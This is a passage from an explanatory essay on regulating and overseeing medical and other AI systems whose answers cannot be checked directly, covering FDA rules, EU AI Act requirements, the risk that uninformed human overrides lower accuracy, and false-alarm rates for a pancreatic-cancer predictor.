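If a system fails the test, the FDA regulates it as a device and can require evidence that it is safe and effective. The law therefore relies on the doctor's judgement when the doctor can check the reasoning, and otherwise on evidence of how the system performs. This division is sensible, but it depends on how good the evidence is.

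The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. The main requirements that bear on unverifiable answers are:

- **Human oversight (Article 14):** the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
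- **Accuracy (Article 15):** a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its instructions must state that level and how the developer measured it.
- **Monitoring (Article 72):** the developer must collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release.

The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the date its high-risk rules would start applying to AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so developers should check the current text of the Act before planning around either date.

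The accuracy rule sets no minimum score. The developer of a twenty-year predictor could report its accuracy on old records, which might differ from its accuracy on today's patients. The high-risk list also covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not general forecasts of growth or unemployment. A government can use such a forecast without meeting these requirements, even if the forecast affects millions of people.

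### Review by someone who can't do the task

Human oversight can make results worse if the reviewer can't tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A reviewer who can't do the task overrides 20 answers at random. On average, this turns 16 right answers into wrong ones and 4 wrong answers into right ones, so accuracy falls from 80% to 68%. Overriding helps only if the system is wrong in more than half of the cases the reviewer picks.

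Doctors don't always make an AI system's answers more accurate, even on tasks they can do themselves. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which AI help improved doctors' diagnoses, but the doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

A reviewer can still be useful by checking for things the system doesn't account for. A radiologist who can't see the texture that triggered REDMOD's warning can see that the patient moved during the scan or that part of the pancreas is missing from the image. A doctor may know that the patient has had surgery that changed how the pancreas looks. These are good reasons to reject a warning, because they suggest that the system's track record doesn't apply to this case. A healthy-looking pancreas isn't a good reason, because REDMOD is meant for scans that look healthy.

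Durán and Jongsma compare medical AI with MRI scanners, which doctors use responsibly without fully understanding how they work. The comparison is fair but limited, because technicians can test an MRI scanner at any time by scanning an object whose contents they know, while nobody can make a similar test object for a forecast of the economy in 2050.

How people should act on an answer also depends on how much harm would follow if it were wrong. If 1% of the people scanned were going to develop pancreatic cancer, REDMOD would raise roughly 25 false alarms for each correct warning. If only 1% of its warnings were correct, it would raise 99 false alarms for each correct one. At either ratio, a follow-up scan might be worthwhile if finding the cancer early helps the patient, but removing the pancreas because of the warning alone would be unreasonable.
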